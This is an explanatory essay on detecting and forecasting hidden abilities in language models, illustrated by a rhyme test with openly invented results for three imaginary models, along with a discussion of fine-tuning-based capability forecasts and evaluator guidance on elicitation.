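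The last test lets the model write out its reasoning or use tools. Success shows what the whole system can do, which matters most to users, but not that the model could have answered in one step. A tool may also supply the ability itself. For example, a model can check a rhyme by looking up both words in a pronouncing dictionary, without knowing how they sound. Failure may come from one bad step, so the tester should read the steps before deciding that the ability is missing.

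### Does a model know that "night" and "kite" rhyme?

Liao and Shi use "night" and "kite" to illustrate a rhyme that the spelling doesn't show. Asking a model about this pair alone reveals little, because a guess is right half the time and the model may have seen the example in training. A tester would need many similar pairs, half of which rhyme. The table gives invented results for three imaginary models, in percent correct. Guessing would score 50% on every test except naming a pronunciation.

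| Test | Example | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | night, kite | 52 | 51 | 53 |
| Letters separated | n i g h t, k i t e | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Comparison with visible units | red BLUE green, black BLUE green | 97 | 96 | 54 |
| Pronunciations supplied | N AY T, K AY T | 95 | 94 | 55 |
| Pronunciation requested | How does "night" sound? | 93 | 20 | 92 |
| Probe for rhyme | Internal activity for both words | 84 | 54 | 57 |
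| Light fine-tuning | 200 pairs from other rhyme families | 88 | 56 | 58 |
| Written steps | Both pronunciations, then the answer | 89 | 52 | 56 |

The three models look equally bad at rhyme when asked the plain question, but they fail for different reasons. Model A has a hidden ability. It can give the pronunciations and compare them, but it doesn't do both in one step. Its score with written steps matches the prediction from its accuracy on each step. It gets both pronunciations right for about 86% of pairs (0.93 × 0.93) and then compares them correctly 95% of the time. If it guesses on the other 14% of pairs, the predicted score is 89%.

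Model B can compare sounds but hasn't learned enough pronunciations. Model C has learned the pronunciations but can't compare sequences, even sequences of colors, so teaching it more about sounds wouldn't help. Separating the letters barely helped any of the models, so a tester who tried only that would have wrongly concluded that Model A couldn't rhyme.

A claim that a model lacks an ability can be tested. If Model B had a hidden ability to rhyme, it should improve on at least some of the tests that get around the format. It doesn't, and it also fails when asked directly for pronunciations. Someone could still find a prompt that works, but they would have to explain all these failures. Real results would be less tidy, since a model might pronounce common words like "night" correctly but not rare ones like "blight".

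### Fine-tuning as a forecast

Fine-tuning may also help predict what future models will do. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied tasks on which small models did no better than guessing. Fine-tuned models began to improve at an earlier stage than models that only saw examples in a prompt, and with more fine-tuning data they began to improve even earlier.

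They measured a model's stage by its pretraining loss L, the average error in its predictions of ordinary text, which falls as the model improves. Accuracy stays flat until the loss falls below a threshold E, then rises:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is roughly the score from guessing, and A sets how fast accuracy rises. The threshold depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

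They fitted k, α and C to small models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in a prompt to predict the point where models start to succeed without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues used only models with 3 billion parameters to predict when models with 7 and 13 billion would begin to improve. The predictions worked for models with up to 4.3 times as much training computation on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on a test of common sense. The larger models already existed, so these weren't real forecasts. They also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but nobody could check that because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion.

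The researchers don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or speeds up its development. That may not matter for a forecast, provided the threshold keeps moving in a regular way. But they tested only models that differed in size and amount of training data. A new tokenizer or a tendency to write out steps could improve letter counting without changing the trend they measured. Pretraining loss per token also isn't comparable between models with different tokenizers.

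### What do evaluators recommend?

Elicitation is evaluators' term for the search for a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* reports that it can improve results as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. Snell and colleagues made successful predictions only for smaller increases in computation, so a forecast based on poorly prompted models could be out of date before anyone trains a larger one.

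Recent guidance treats elicitation as part of the test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI must use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize the risk of underestimating a model and match what likely misusers could do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to list their elicitation methods and gives full credit only if they include enough detail for outsiders to judge those methods.

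Trying many prompts creates the opposite risk, that one scores well by chance. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 yes-or-no questions with a model that only guesses. Each prompt has about a 10% chance of scoring 60% or more, so the chance that at least one does is about 88%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by splitting the questions. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their prompts on 70% to 80%, and report results only on the rest, which they don't look at while tuning. They also record every setting they tried, including those they discarded.

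Evaluators also have to decide which failures count. METR (2024), an organization that tests AI systems, sorts failures into three groups. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly every task, real failures have no obvious fix, and tradeoffs have a fix that helps with one task but may cause problems on others. Miscounting letters is best classed as a tradeoff, because spelling out every word would help with counting but waste tokens on most other tasks. METR called its recommendations "reasoned guesses" and hadn't validated the categories.

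Its most useful suggestion for hidden abilities is to have a second team try to beat the first team's result. This doesn't prove that no better method exists, but it avoids relying on one team's ideas. Even with such precautions, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests weren't enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

### Will the gap close suddenly?

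A failure that depends on format is poor evidence that a skill is missing, and it can end abruptly. GPT-3's early poems rhymed poorly, but within three years language models could rhyme well. If a model already succeeds when it writes out its steps, users could see a sudden improvement once developers make that the default, because the model doesn't need to learn anything new. Of the three routes to a sudden jump, this is the exposed skill.

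But such gaps can also last for years, so knowing that an ability is hidden doesn't tell a forecaster when it will appear. Developers have had little reason to give up subword tokens, and in late 2025, more than five years after Branwen described how tokens hide letters, leading models could still fail variations of the "strawberry" question.

Nobody can list every relevant change in advance. A list of promising formats written in 2020 would not have included the change in training that apparently let models rhyme fluently in 2022.

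Forecasters can still make testable predictions if they name the change they expect to raise a model's score. For Model A, they would predict that its score will jump to about 89% as soon as it writes out pronunciations before answering. Model B would need to learn more pronunciations, so changing the prompt shouldn't help it much. Model C would need to get better at comparing sequences, so its score on the color lists should rise before or along with its score on rhyme. If Model C learned to rhyme while still failing with the colors, the tester's explanation of its failure would probably be wrong.
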